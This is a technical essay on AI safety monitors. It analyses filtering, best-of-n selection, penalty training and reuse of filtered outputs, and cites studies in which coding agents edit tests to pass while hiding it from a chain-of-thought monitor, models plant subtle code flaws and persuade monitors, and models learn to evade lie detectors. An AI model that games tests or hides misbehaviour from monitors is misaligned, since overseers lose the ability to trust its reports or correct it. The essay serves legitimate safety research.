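The theorem about light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and it can fail without that assumption. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score has normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4 for middling outputs, those with quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But as the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted outputs goes to zero, because a very high score is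 far more likely to come from a middling output with a lucky error than from an excellent one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. When quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, selection remains useful whatever the correlation between them. But if error varies more than quality, and is high enough when quality is low, the score is misleading and even mild selection does harm.

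In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and the worst outputs tend to receive the largest errors. Strict selection then drives quality down to its lowest possible value, which is worse than having no filter. Quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is then an even stronger sign of a very bad output. The independent case would suggest the opposite. This is one constructed example, so it is weak evidence of how often real monitors behave this way. It is still the more worrying case for safety, because a monitor's largest errors could well be on the strangest and most harmful outputs.

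### Recent results on best-of-n

A monitor's average accuracy gives little protection against this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary outputs is only 0.01. The score could still be completely wrong on one output in 10,000, because an error of 1 at that rate adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. Best-of-10,000 sampling has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one such output, and if the error is in that output's favour, it will probably be selected.

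In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general version. They bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows as √(N·ε²), where ε² is the score's mean squared error on ordinary outputs. They also construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate. There is therefore a best value of N, which is larger when the score is more accurate.

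Their experiments show that even very strict selection can help if the scorer is good. They drew 8,192 answers per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which is about 8 nats of selection. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers. With the two largest, it increased accuracy by 12% and 13%.

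*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports larger declines with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the same weak reward model. Between the best-performing N and N = 512 (about 5.2 nats), accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Like Gao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues attribute the declines to responses unlike the reward model's training data.

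They tested this idea by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses to GSM8K problems. A response whose features the network predicted poorly was probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. At N = 512, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BBH-Hard. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical response raised BBH-Hard accuracy further, to 22.1%. That supports the extremal explanation but also suggests that the reward model was a poor guide to those tasks in the first place.

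Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability, however many draws the developer makes. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. It made little difference with the two largest reward models.

A developer could also look for the point where selection stops helping, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove in their main theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They describe the result as showing that reward hacking is inevitable,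 but the theorem also allows true quality to improve steadily.

The theorem also seems to need an extra condition, that quality itself turns at most once as the score rises. Without it, the chance that best-of-n picks a good output can turn more than once. Suppose that outputs are good if their scores are between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance of picking a good output is then 40% at n = 1, 60% at n = 4, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar pattern in a numerical example, though they were unsure how reliable the computation was. A developer who finds one peak should therefore not assume that it is the only one.

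### Where safety thresholds lie

These declines show that strict filtering can do harm without an adversary, but most of the evidence comes from selection far stricter than a safety monitor normally applies. At the error rates and assumed base rate used earlier, Claude Code's classifier accepts about 99.5% of commands, which is 0.005 nats of selection. A filter that accepts 90% applies 0.1 nats, compared with 5.2 for best-of-512. At these pass rates, the shape of the error's tail hardly matters, because the 1/q bound limits the harm from even the worst possible errors.

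El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, by which even quite mild selection is too strict, does not work for rare harms because it assumes small errors and a continuous measure of quality. At the rates just used for Claude Code's classifier, the correlation between its verdicts and actual harm is only about 0.38, because most of the commands it flags are harmless. For a correlation that low, the rule gives a minimum pass rate above 100%, which is meaningless. Yet the filter cuts the share of bad commands from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,900.

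Selection can be much stricter on some prompts than the average pass rate suggests. In the earlier resampling example, only 10% of outputs passed on the hard prompts, so resampling until one passed applied 2.3 nats of selection to those prompts. Selection also adds up over a long task. In the earlier case of 100 steps with a 90.1% pass rate at each step, the total is about 10.4 nats, slightly more than best-of-60,000. The two are not equivalent, because a hundred mild choices search for errors differently from one extreme choice, but selection that is mild at each step may not be mild over the whole task.

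A developer can also leave the safe range by changing how the system uses the score. Switching from a filter that accepts 99.5% of outputs to drawing 1,000 candidates and keeping the least suspicious raises selection from 0.005 nats to 5.9, with the same monitor and the same model. The monitor's measured miss rate at the old threshold is almost useless for predicting how it will perform under the stricter selection.

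## Filtering compared with training against the monitor

In all the cases so far, the model stayed the same. Penalty training changes the model, and many researchers expect it to go much worse than filtering. MacDermott's essay gives a simple numerical argument for why it might.

### A hundred training ideas

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights and still be misaligned.

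Suppose 100 ideas match these averages. They produce 10 aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. A developer who discards each failure and tries another random idea ends up with one of the 18 passing models, which has a 50% chance of being aligned. If a second developer penalises failure during training instead, MacDermott expects training to make the small change in each of the 81 misaligned models that would have failed. Every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. The two developers correspond to Alice and Bob in his French-speaker example.

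The 10% is less certain than the 50%, because penalty training would match filtering if it made about 40 of those 81 models aligned. Whether it would depends on which is easier for training to find: a change that makes a model aligned, or one that leaves it misaligned but lets it pass the monitor. MacDermott's set-up favours the second, because every misaligned model that fails has a misaligned model close to it that passes.

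Filtering also has a cost in this example. Before the test, 9% of the models are misaligned in a way that it misses, but among the models that pass, the figure is 50%. (With penalties it would be 90%.)

The same argument applies to filtering single outputs. Discarding outputs wastes much less compute than discarding models, because in his example between four and five training runs fail, on average, for each model accepted. But discarding a bad output, unlike discarding a bad model, leaves the source of the problem in place. If the model that wrote it is misaligned, the monitor has to catch the next bad output as well.

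### Correlated ideas and rare successes

One reader objected that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it is 50% likely to be aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes gets an aligned model 10% of the time, which is no better than with no test.

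The same thing happened with resampling on hard prompts, where enough draws always produced a bad output that passed. According to the reply to this objection, testing helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but this is probably the case even if alignment turns out to be easy.

MacDermott also accepts that aligned models may be rarer, and tests weaker, than in his example. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. He suggests stacking several independent detectors. At these rates it would take seven to raise the chance of alignment above 50%. If aligned models pass each detector 80% of the time and misaligned ones 40%, only about one model in 270 would pass all seven. A developer could not train that many frontier models, though it could easily sample that many short outputs. Even with a perfect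 test, it would need 100 training runs on average to find one aligned model.

Other critics argue that no training objective is neutral towards the test. Ordinary training already rewards some of the behaviour that the test looks for, and there is no reason to think that it rewards exactly the right amount. Their argument is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

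The likelihood ratio is how many times more often aligned models pass the test than misaligned ones. Training on the test probably pushes this ratio towards 1, but it may also raise the odds of alignment before the test, especially if it happens early, while the model is too weak to game the test. In MacDermott's example, the odds of alignment before the test are 1/9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so a model that passes has odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test made 60% of models aligned but left the test uninformative, the chance would be 60%, and no models would be discarded.

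This objection seems right, so filtering is not always the better choice. MacDermott's numbers depend on the assumption that training on the test does not improve alignment, which has to be tested by studying the effects of training.

### Three submodules

In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback seemed no worse than the alternatives as a way to get useful work out of a model. In a comment on the post, davidad disagreed. Human raters tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text such answers are more likely to be right. He argued that filtering preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning breaks it by training the model to produce whatever the raters approve of.

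Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, replied with a toy model that supports davidad. A language model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. They produce random amounts a, b and c, and the model combines them with weights α, β and γ that add up to 1:

truth = αa + βb

persuasiveness = αa + γc.

The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness. Suppose that each weight is 1/3, that a, b and c each have variance 1, and that their averages are 1, 1 and 2. The average output then has persuasiveness 1 and truth 0.67. Among the model's outputs, each extra point of persuasiveness goes with

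1 / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²)

extra points of truth on average, where σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of a and c. Here that is half a point, so outputs with persuasiveness 2 have an average truth of about 1.17. Finding them takes fairly strict selection, since only about 1.7% of outputs are at least that persuasive.

Now suppose reinforcement learning can change the weights but not the submodules. It puts all the weight on C, which has the highest average persuasiveness. The model's average persuasiveness is then 2, the same as that of the selected outputs, but its truth is 0.

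This outcome depends on C being stronger than A. If the averages of A and C are swapped, reinforcement learning puts all the weight on A and does better than filtering:

| Averages of A, B and C | Truth with no selection | Truth when selecting outputs at persuasiveness 2 | Truth after reinforcement learning to an average persuasiveness of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

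Marks argued that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever causes high scores, while filtering depends only on what correlates with them. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, described changing the weights as an intervention on the model's internal causes. On that view, reinforcement learning can produce causal Goodhart, but filtering cannot.

The toy model also shows why a developer might want to train anyway. If C's average were 4, the trained model would average 4 in persuasiveness, but a developer who only filtered would have to draw about 2.7 million outputs to find one that persuasive.

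Marks doubted that the example explains much of what happens in practice, because best-of-n also lowers quality in real experiments, such as those by Gao and colleagues, but not in the toy model. Paul Christiano pointed out that the trained model in the example cannot produce the distribution that filtering gives, because its submodules are fixed and their weights add up to 1, so putting more weight on one means putting less on the others. He worried that modelling training this way leads directly to the conclusion that training always trades truth for persuasion.

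### Does a KL penalty remove the difference?

Shlegeris gave a more general argument against davidad. Developers often add a second penalty to reinforcement learning, proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. If training maximises the average score M minus λ times this divergence, the best possible result is

P′(x) = P(x)·e^(M(x)/λ) / Z,

where P(x) is the original probability of output x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the formula for filtering, with e^(M(x)/λ)/Z in place of a(x)/q. It changes the proportions of what the model already produces and does nothing else. Shlegeris concluded that it need not cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-n does.

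For a pass/fail monitor, the match is very close. The formula raises an output's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, and the result approaches the filtered distribution as λ shrinks. In the three-submodule example, reweighting outputs this way until their average persuasiveness is 2 gives an average truth of 1.17, the same as selection. The truth of 0 came from a training process that could not reach this reweighted distribution.

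LawrenceC, another commenter, replied that the argument fails if the score can be wrong by a huge amount. Suppose there are a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. A filter that accepts scores above 99 passes about 10,000 normal sentences and the adversarial one, so about one in 10,000 accepted sentences is adversarial. Under the KL formula, keeping the adversarial sentence below half of all outputs requires a λ of more than about 7,200. But at that setting, training achieves almost nothing, because it favours the highest-scoring normal sentence only 1.4% more than the lowest-scoring one.

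This is a problem for reward models with unbounded scores. It matters less for safety monitors, which usually give a verdict or a score within a fixed range. LawrenceC notes that clipping extreme scores also avoids the problem.

In practice, training may not get close to the ideal. davidad accepted that the KL penalty can be equivalent to filtering in theory, but expected the model to collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs before the penalty could restore variety. In response, LawrenceC suggested using a larger penalty.

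The experiments don't clearly support either side. Shlegeris cited Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning and best-of-n gave similar true quality at the same proxy score. LawrenceC added that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model to reach that score. Jenner suggested that filtering may look safer only because nobody filters strictly enough to match what training achieves.

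The ideal formula is also less reassuring when the reward depends on completing a task as well as passing a monitor. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard coding task. It fails without cheating 9,889 times, solves the task 10 times, cheats openly 100 times and cheats without visible signs once. A filter that catches open cheating leaves hidden cheating at about one in 9,900 attempts. Training that rewards only attempts that complete the task and pass the monitor favours only the 10 solutions and the one hidden cheat. Even if training only reweights what the model already does, it can raise hidden cheating to one in 11 attempts.

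A filter that required both conditions and resampled until an attempt met them would reach the same figure. So the increase comes from selecting for success on a task where cheating succeeds, while using a monitor that removes only the cheating it detects. Penalty training usually has both features, whereas a filter that only drops flagged outputs has just the second.

### OpenAI's experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, compared the two uses of a monitor directly. They trained coding agents on small codebases with failing tests and rewarded an agent when all the tests passed. They told the agents not to edit the tests but left them able to, so that cheating would be easy to measure. A solution counted as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after the researchers restored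 the original tests. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the agent's chain of thought.

The first agent trained without a penalty. It cheated more and more often, but it usually stated its plan in its chain of thought, and from about halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. The monitor never changed during training, and it caught more because the agent's reasoning became more explicit about cheating.

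The second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. Throughout training, it produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the first agent. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the chain of thought discussed possible fixes and which files to check, and then the agent changed a test to always pass.

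This is obfuscation, and good evidence of evasion in the sense used here. The two agents had the same tasks and the same opportunities to cheat, but only the agent whose reward depended on the monitor's verdict learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning.

Baker and colleagues then used the same monitor as a filter on both agents. For each task, they drew up to 32 solutions, stopping at the first one that passed the monitor. They did not report a best-of-n test. Early in training, the penalised agent delivered more honest solutions than the first agent and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent's rate of accepted cheating rose quickly, while the first agent's stayed low.

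The filter kept the first agent's rate low partly by delivering nothing when it rejected all 32 of the agent's draws, which happened often midway through training. The penalised agent always produced at least one accepted solution, and the filter barely changed what that agent delivered. A developer who judged the two agents by how often they passed the monitor would have wrongly chosen the penalised one.

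Some of the first agent's bad outputs still got past the filter. When an agent has never trained on the monitor's verdict, such outputs get through because of the monitor's chance errors and blind spots, although Baker and colleagues describe what remains after this kind of filtering as adversarial with respect to the monitor.

The early gains show that a little penalty training can help, so in principle a developer could stop before obfuscation begins. Baker and colleagues could see when it began because the tasks they built had a separate measure of cheating. They warn that developers may lack such a measure for more complicated tasks, and would then see only that the monitor had stopped raising flags.

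The experiment also made obfuscation unusually easy, because the monitor could not see the agent's actions and the agent could hide a cheat just by leaving it out of its reasoning. Josh Levy, commenting on the paper, argued that if the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheat in both the reasoning and the actions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheats were possible only because of this restriction, and that more complex ones may be harder to carry out without visible reasoning. The missing information probably affected the result a lot. In a separate training run of a more advanced model, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught 95% of instances of two common cheats, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs.

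### The case for training on some monitors

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues from results like these that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends a softer industry norm, under which developers should, all else being equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

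*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that both positions may rule out too much. It draws on interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's point that all training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on judgements of a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no principled reason to allow this but forbid training on internal activations. The important question is which proxies stop tracking good behaviour under training, and that question is empirical.

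The essay collects several results that suggest some monitors can still work after a model is trained against them. In one, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to plant hidden flaws in code without a monitor noticing. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the flaw was harmless. But when both monitors were part of the training signal, reasoning no longer helped the model plant flaws undetected. This fits Levy's criticism because it suggests that evasion gets harder when a model has to hide the same thing in two places. The model's failure is weaker evidence than a success would have been, because a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still evade both monitors.

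The research organisation FAR trained models with a lie detector that read their activations, on data where human raters preferred lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained on their own fresh outputs learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or if a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest original model.

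The effect of the KL penalty is what we would expect from Shlegeris's argument, since a model that stays close to an honest original has little evasion to amplify. The accuracy result also suggests that whether penalties produce honesty or evasion can depend on fairly small differences between detectors. This is a problem for a developer who cannot measure the detector's accuracy on the lies that matter. A model that lies in up to a quarter of cases also still needs a monitor.

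A framework by Kaufmann and colleagues may explain why Baker and colleagues' experiment went badly. It classifies rewards on the chain of thought by how they relate to the reward on outputs. The two rewards conflict when earning the output reward requires reasoning that the chain-of-thought reward punishes. Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on conflicting rewards makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor. In Baker and colleagues' coding tasks, the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor punished writing about it. A reward for clear, readable reasoning would probably conflict much less with the tests.

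*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also favours gentler responses to a flagged output than penalising it. A developer could identify the general principle that the output broke and train the model to reason about it, fix the task that made cheating possible, or exclude flagged outputs from the training data.

### Keeping a monitor in reserve

The researcher Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that there is a reason to treat outputs and internals differently. If a developer trains on outputs, the chain of thought and the activations remain independent checks. If the developer trains on the activations and then sees no more bad behaviour, the model may have improved or it may have learned to hide its activations, and the developer has no check further upstream to tell which. On this view, the important thing is to keep a monitor that isn't used in training, whatever data it uses.

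Nanda answered that a held-out monitor need not be a completely different technique. If training defeats a simple linear probe, a more complex probe may still work. He is more worried about training against a probe that the developer keeps refitting, because that could teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed during training, the developer can probably fit a new one afterwards and use it as a check.

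The two sides are closer than Mowshowitz's rule suggests. The 2026 essay agrees that monitors are much more useful for evaluation if they are kept out of training, and it proposes training on some and reserving others. Unlike Schoen, it suggests that with enough different monitors, it might be safe to train on all of them. That seems hard to justify on present evidence, and without a held-out monitor, the developer would have no good way to find out whether it had worked.

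Keeping a monitor out of training also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the chains of thought of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. Even a monitor that stays out of training is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the monitors used in training. Iyengar's judges often accepted the same wrong answers, so a second language model with a different prompt may be a poor choice for the reserved monitor.

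## What happens when the outputs that pass become training data

A developer who keeps a monitor's score out of the reward may still train on its verdicts by fine-tuning on outputs that passed the filter. These outputs are convenient training data, and *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes fine-tuning on filtered or curated examples as the predominant way to fine-tune language models. The training data contains neither the scores nor the flagged outputs, but because the monitor determined which examples were included, training on them pushes the model in the same direction as a reward for passing.

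### The first training step

As before, P(x) is the probability that the model writes x, and a(x) is the chance that the monitor accepts it. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the change in the model's weights that raises the quantity fastest. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs raises their average log-probability. When training starts, those outputs have the distribution P(x)·a(x)/q, so on average the first step follows

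(1/q) · Σ P(x)·a(x)·∇ln P(x).

Now suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that does not. The average reward is then the pass rate, Σ P(x)·a(x). Since ∇P(x) equals P(x)·∇ln P(x), the gradient of the pass rate is

Σ P(x)·a(x)·∇ln P(x).

The two expressions differ only by the factor 1/q, which scales the step without changing its direction. So the first step of fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs is a policy-gradient step, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with passing the monitor as the reward.

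If nothing else enters the reward, penalising flagged outputs initially moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on accepted outputs. The penalty changes the rewards for accepted and flagged outputs from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1. This subtracts a constant from every reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged because the outputs' probabilities always add up to 1.

Fine-tuning on the outputs that pass maximises a lower bound on the trained model's pass rate. Let a(x) be the probability that the monitor passes output x, and let w(x) be how many times more likely the trained model is to write x than the original model was. The trained model's pass rate is the average of a(x)·w(x) over the original model's outputs. Qin and Springenberg use the fact that w is always at least 1 + ln w, so replacing w with 1 + ln w gives the lower bound. The bound is exact at w = 1, where training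 starts, and gets looser as the model moves away from the original.

A model that perfectly fits one batch of accepted outputs reproduces the filtered distribution, in which no output is more than 1/q times as likely as before, where q is the fraction of the original model's outputs that pass. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new outputs from the updated model and, without a KL penalty, continues until only the outputs with the highest chance of passing remain.

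Dropping flagged outputs is also less disruptive than penalizing them. On a fixed set of outputs, training can keep reducing the penalty by making the flagged ones ever less likely, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the negative examples leaves an objective with an upper bound and keeps the model closer to the model that generated the data. However, the model can improve only so far before the developer has to sample new outputs.

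Qin and Springenberg treat the loose bound as an inefficiency and tighten it by reweighting the accepted examples as training proceeds. On reasoning tasks, this method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It is a little worrying for a safety filter, because the reweighting brings training on accepted outputs closer to full reinforcement learning on the monitor's verdict.

### Several rounds

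A developer can repeat the process by drawing outputs, filtering them, retraining the model and drawing again. If the model fits the filtered data perfectly each time, then after k rounds it writes x with probability

P(x)·a(x)^k / (q₁·q₂·…·q_k),

where q₁ is the pass rate in round one, and so on. The limits from the separate rounds multiply, so k rounds can make an output at most 1/(q₁·q₂·…·q_k) times as likely as it was originally. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this kind of selection in a footnote on evolution, where the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next. They call it an important case but leave it out of their basic models.

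If the monitor is deterministic, a(x) is 0 or 1 for each exact text, so a(x)^k equals a(x) and filtering changes nothing after the first round. This assumes a model that memorises exactly which texts passed. Real models generalise from their examples, so it is more realistic to let x be a kind of output and a(x) the share of that kind that the monitor accepts. The compounding then applies to deterministic monitors too.

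Repeated filtering is also closely related to reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators whose users pick a favourite from K candidates, after which a developer retrains the generator on the favourites. One round can make an image at most K times as likely, the same limit as for best-of-n. When K is large, t rounds give exactly the distribution that maximises the users' reward r with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. A filter fits this formula if r is ln a(x). In Shlegeris's notation, k rounds of reuse then amount to ideal reinforcement learning on ln a(x) with λ = 1/k, so every extra round weakens the penalty that keeps the model close to the original.

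Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the developer trains only on the selected images, the process converges on those with the highest reward and loses all others. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained. When they favoured images that a classifier labelled as planes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A safety monitor that gives some harmless topics higher suspicion scores than others could make those topics rarer in the same way.

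Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the drift. When about two thirds of the training images were real, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the generator can move, and the same argument works for a filter. If a fraction f of each round's data is filtered and the rest comes from the original model, then no output ever becomes more than

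(1 − f) / (1 − f/q₁)

times as likely as it was originally, however many rounds the developer runs. This requires f to be smaller than q₁. With a first pass rate of 90.1% and an even mix, the limit is 1.12.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a generator when someone deliberately corrupted the selection. The adversary there is whoever picks the images, so the equivalent for a filter would be a sabotaged monitor, not a misbehaving model.

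### Six rounds of reuse

Suppose that 90% of a model's outputs are honest, 9.9% are plainly bad and 0.1% are bad in a way that evades the monitor. The monitor accepts 99% of the honest outputs, 10% of the plainly bad ones and 99% of the evasive ones. The developer retrains the model on the outputs that pass, and the retrained model produces the three kinds in exactly the same proportions as that data.

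If the monitor is the only test, training on the outputs that pass cuts bad outputs from 10% to 1.2% after one round, and they level off at about 0.11%. By then nearly all the remaining bad outputs are evasive, but evasive outputs are hardly more common than the 0.10% they started at, because they pass no more often than honest outputs do.

Developers usually want training data that also solves the task. Suppose that honest outputs succeed 30% of the time and that bad outputs, which cheat, always succeed. The developer keeps only the outputs that pass both tests. In each round this keeps 29.7% of honest outputs, 10% of plainly bad ones and 99% of evasive ones. The ratio of evasive to honest outputs after k rounds is

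(1/900) · (10/3)^k,

which passes one in round six.

| Rounds of reuse | All bad outputs, monitor only | Plainly bad, monitor and task | Evasive, monitor and task | Share flagged, monitor and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.22% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.1% | 12% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.03% | 31% | 1.0% |
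| 6 | 0.11% | 0.01% | 60% | 1.0% |

Both versions use the same monitor, with the same error rates, and the same training method. As in the earlier example of hidden cheating on a coding task, reuse became dangerous because the task rewarded misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Under the multiplied limits, six rounds with the monitor alone can make an output at most 1.18 times as likely as it was originally. Adding the task requirement raises that maximum to 641 times, and the evasive outputs reach 604 times.

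The developer would have trouble noticing the problem, because the share of outputs that the monitor flags falls every round and settles at 1%, the false-alarm rate for honest work. Task success dips from 37% to 32% over the first two rounds and then climbs to 72%. A careful audit after round two would find a real improvement, since the total share of bad outputs has fallen from 10% to 2.4%. The problem develops later, from a kind of bad output that was too rare at the start for most audits to detect.

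How fast this happens depends on how much of an advantage cheating gives. If honest outputs succeeded 90% of the time, the evasive ones would need 65 rounds to overtake them. The example keeps honest success fixed at 30%, but training on successful honest outputs should raise it, which would delay the point at which evasive outputs overtake them. Cheating has a larger advantage on harder tasks. If honest outputs succeeded only 5% of the time, even plainly bad outputs would double relative to honest ones each round, although the monitor catches 90% of them.

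In this example, catching just over 70% of evasive outputs would cancel the advantage that cheating gives, so the monitor doesn't need to catch them all. Mixing in original data also helps, but the first-round pass rate is now only 28%, so the limit above holds only if filtered outputs make up less than 28% of the training data. If they make up 20%, evasive outputs could never become more than about 2.8 times as common as they were at the start.

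### One round with a good filter

When a model trained on filtered data misbehaves, the cause may be leakage, in which the filter missed some bad examples and the model copied them. The misbehaviour is evasion only if it has shifted towards forms that the monitor misses.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested a single round of reuse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems whose prompts leaked the answer. In the maths problems, the leak looked like a problem ID. The models learned to copy the leaked answer while writing plausible reasoning. To detect copying, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and counted a response as truly correct only if the model's answer stayed correct.

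Wang and colleagues stopped the training before copying became dominant, sampled answers from the half-trained model and kept the correct ones. They then removed the answers that looked copied and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Their filter, GRIFT, computes how the model's weights would have to change to make an answer more likely, rather than judging the text itself. It compresses this into a short list of numbers and sorts the answers into two clusters. A strong language model then reviews 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the copying. They compared GRIFT with random selection and with TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see how soon it can give the answer.

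The table shows the model's true accuracy and the share of its answers that were correct only because of the leak, calculated as its accuracy with the leak minus its true accuracy.

| Model | Maths, truly correct | Maths, correct only through the leak | Code, truly correct | Code, correct only through the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained model | 30.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 38.7% |
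| Fine-tuned after TRACE | 35.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT | 37.1% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 9.5% |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 65.7% |

The random selection shows the effect of requiring only success. Many of the correct answers involved copying, and a round of fine-tuning on them made the model copy more on the coding problems. GRIFT reversed this and improved true accuracy on both tasks, though a model trained on problems without leaks did better, at 48.4% on maths and 36.5% on code. On a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where the loophole was lucky guessing, GRIFT raised accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for random selection.

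The copying that remained after GRIFT is best explained as leakage. Of the maths answers that GRIFT kept, 88% passed the swap test (compared with 71% for TRACE), so about one in eight was probably copied and still went into the training data. These results don't show whether the remaining copying had shifted towards a form that GRIFT misses, and a single round gives such a shift little time to build up. On code, TRACE did worse than random selection, perhaps because it kept copied answers it couldn't detect or threw away too many answers that weren't copied.

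Wang and colleagues also report that GRIFT becomes less accurate once more than 90% of answers are copied, because its clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. If copying got through the filter and rose to that level over several rounds of reuse, the filter would become less accurate when the developer most needed it.

### Filtering in every training step

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of evasion. The researchers trained a very small language model (135 million parameters) on six toy tasks whose reward included a bonus for an unwanted behaviour. In one task, the model answered simple questions such as "What colour is a banana?" A correct answer earned 1 point, and on some questions each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earned another 0.1. The monitor flagged the last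 three words but never "indeed".

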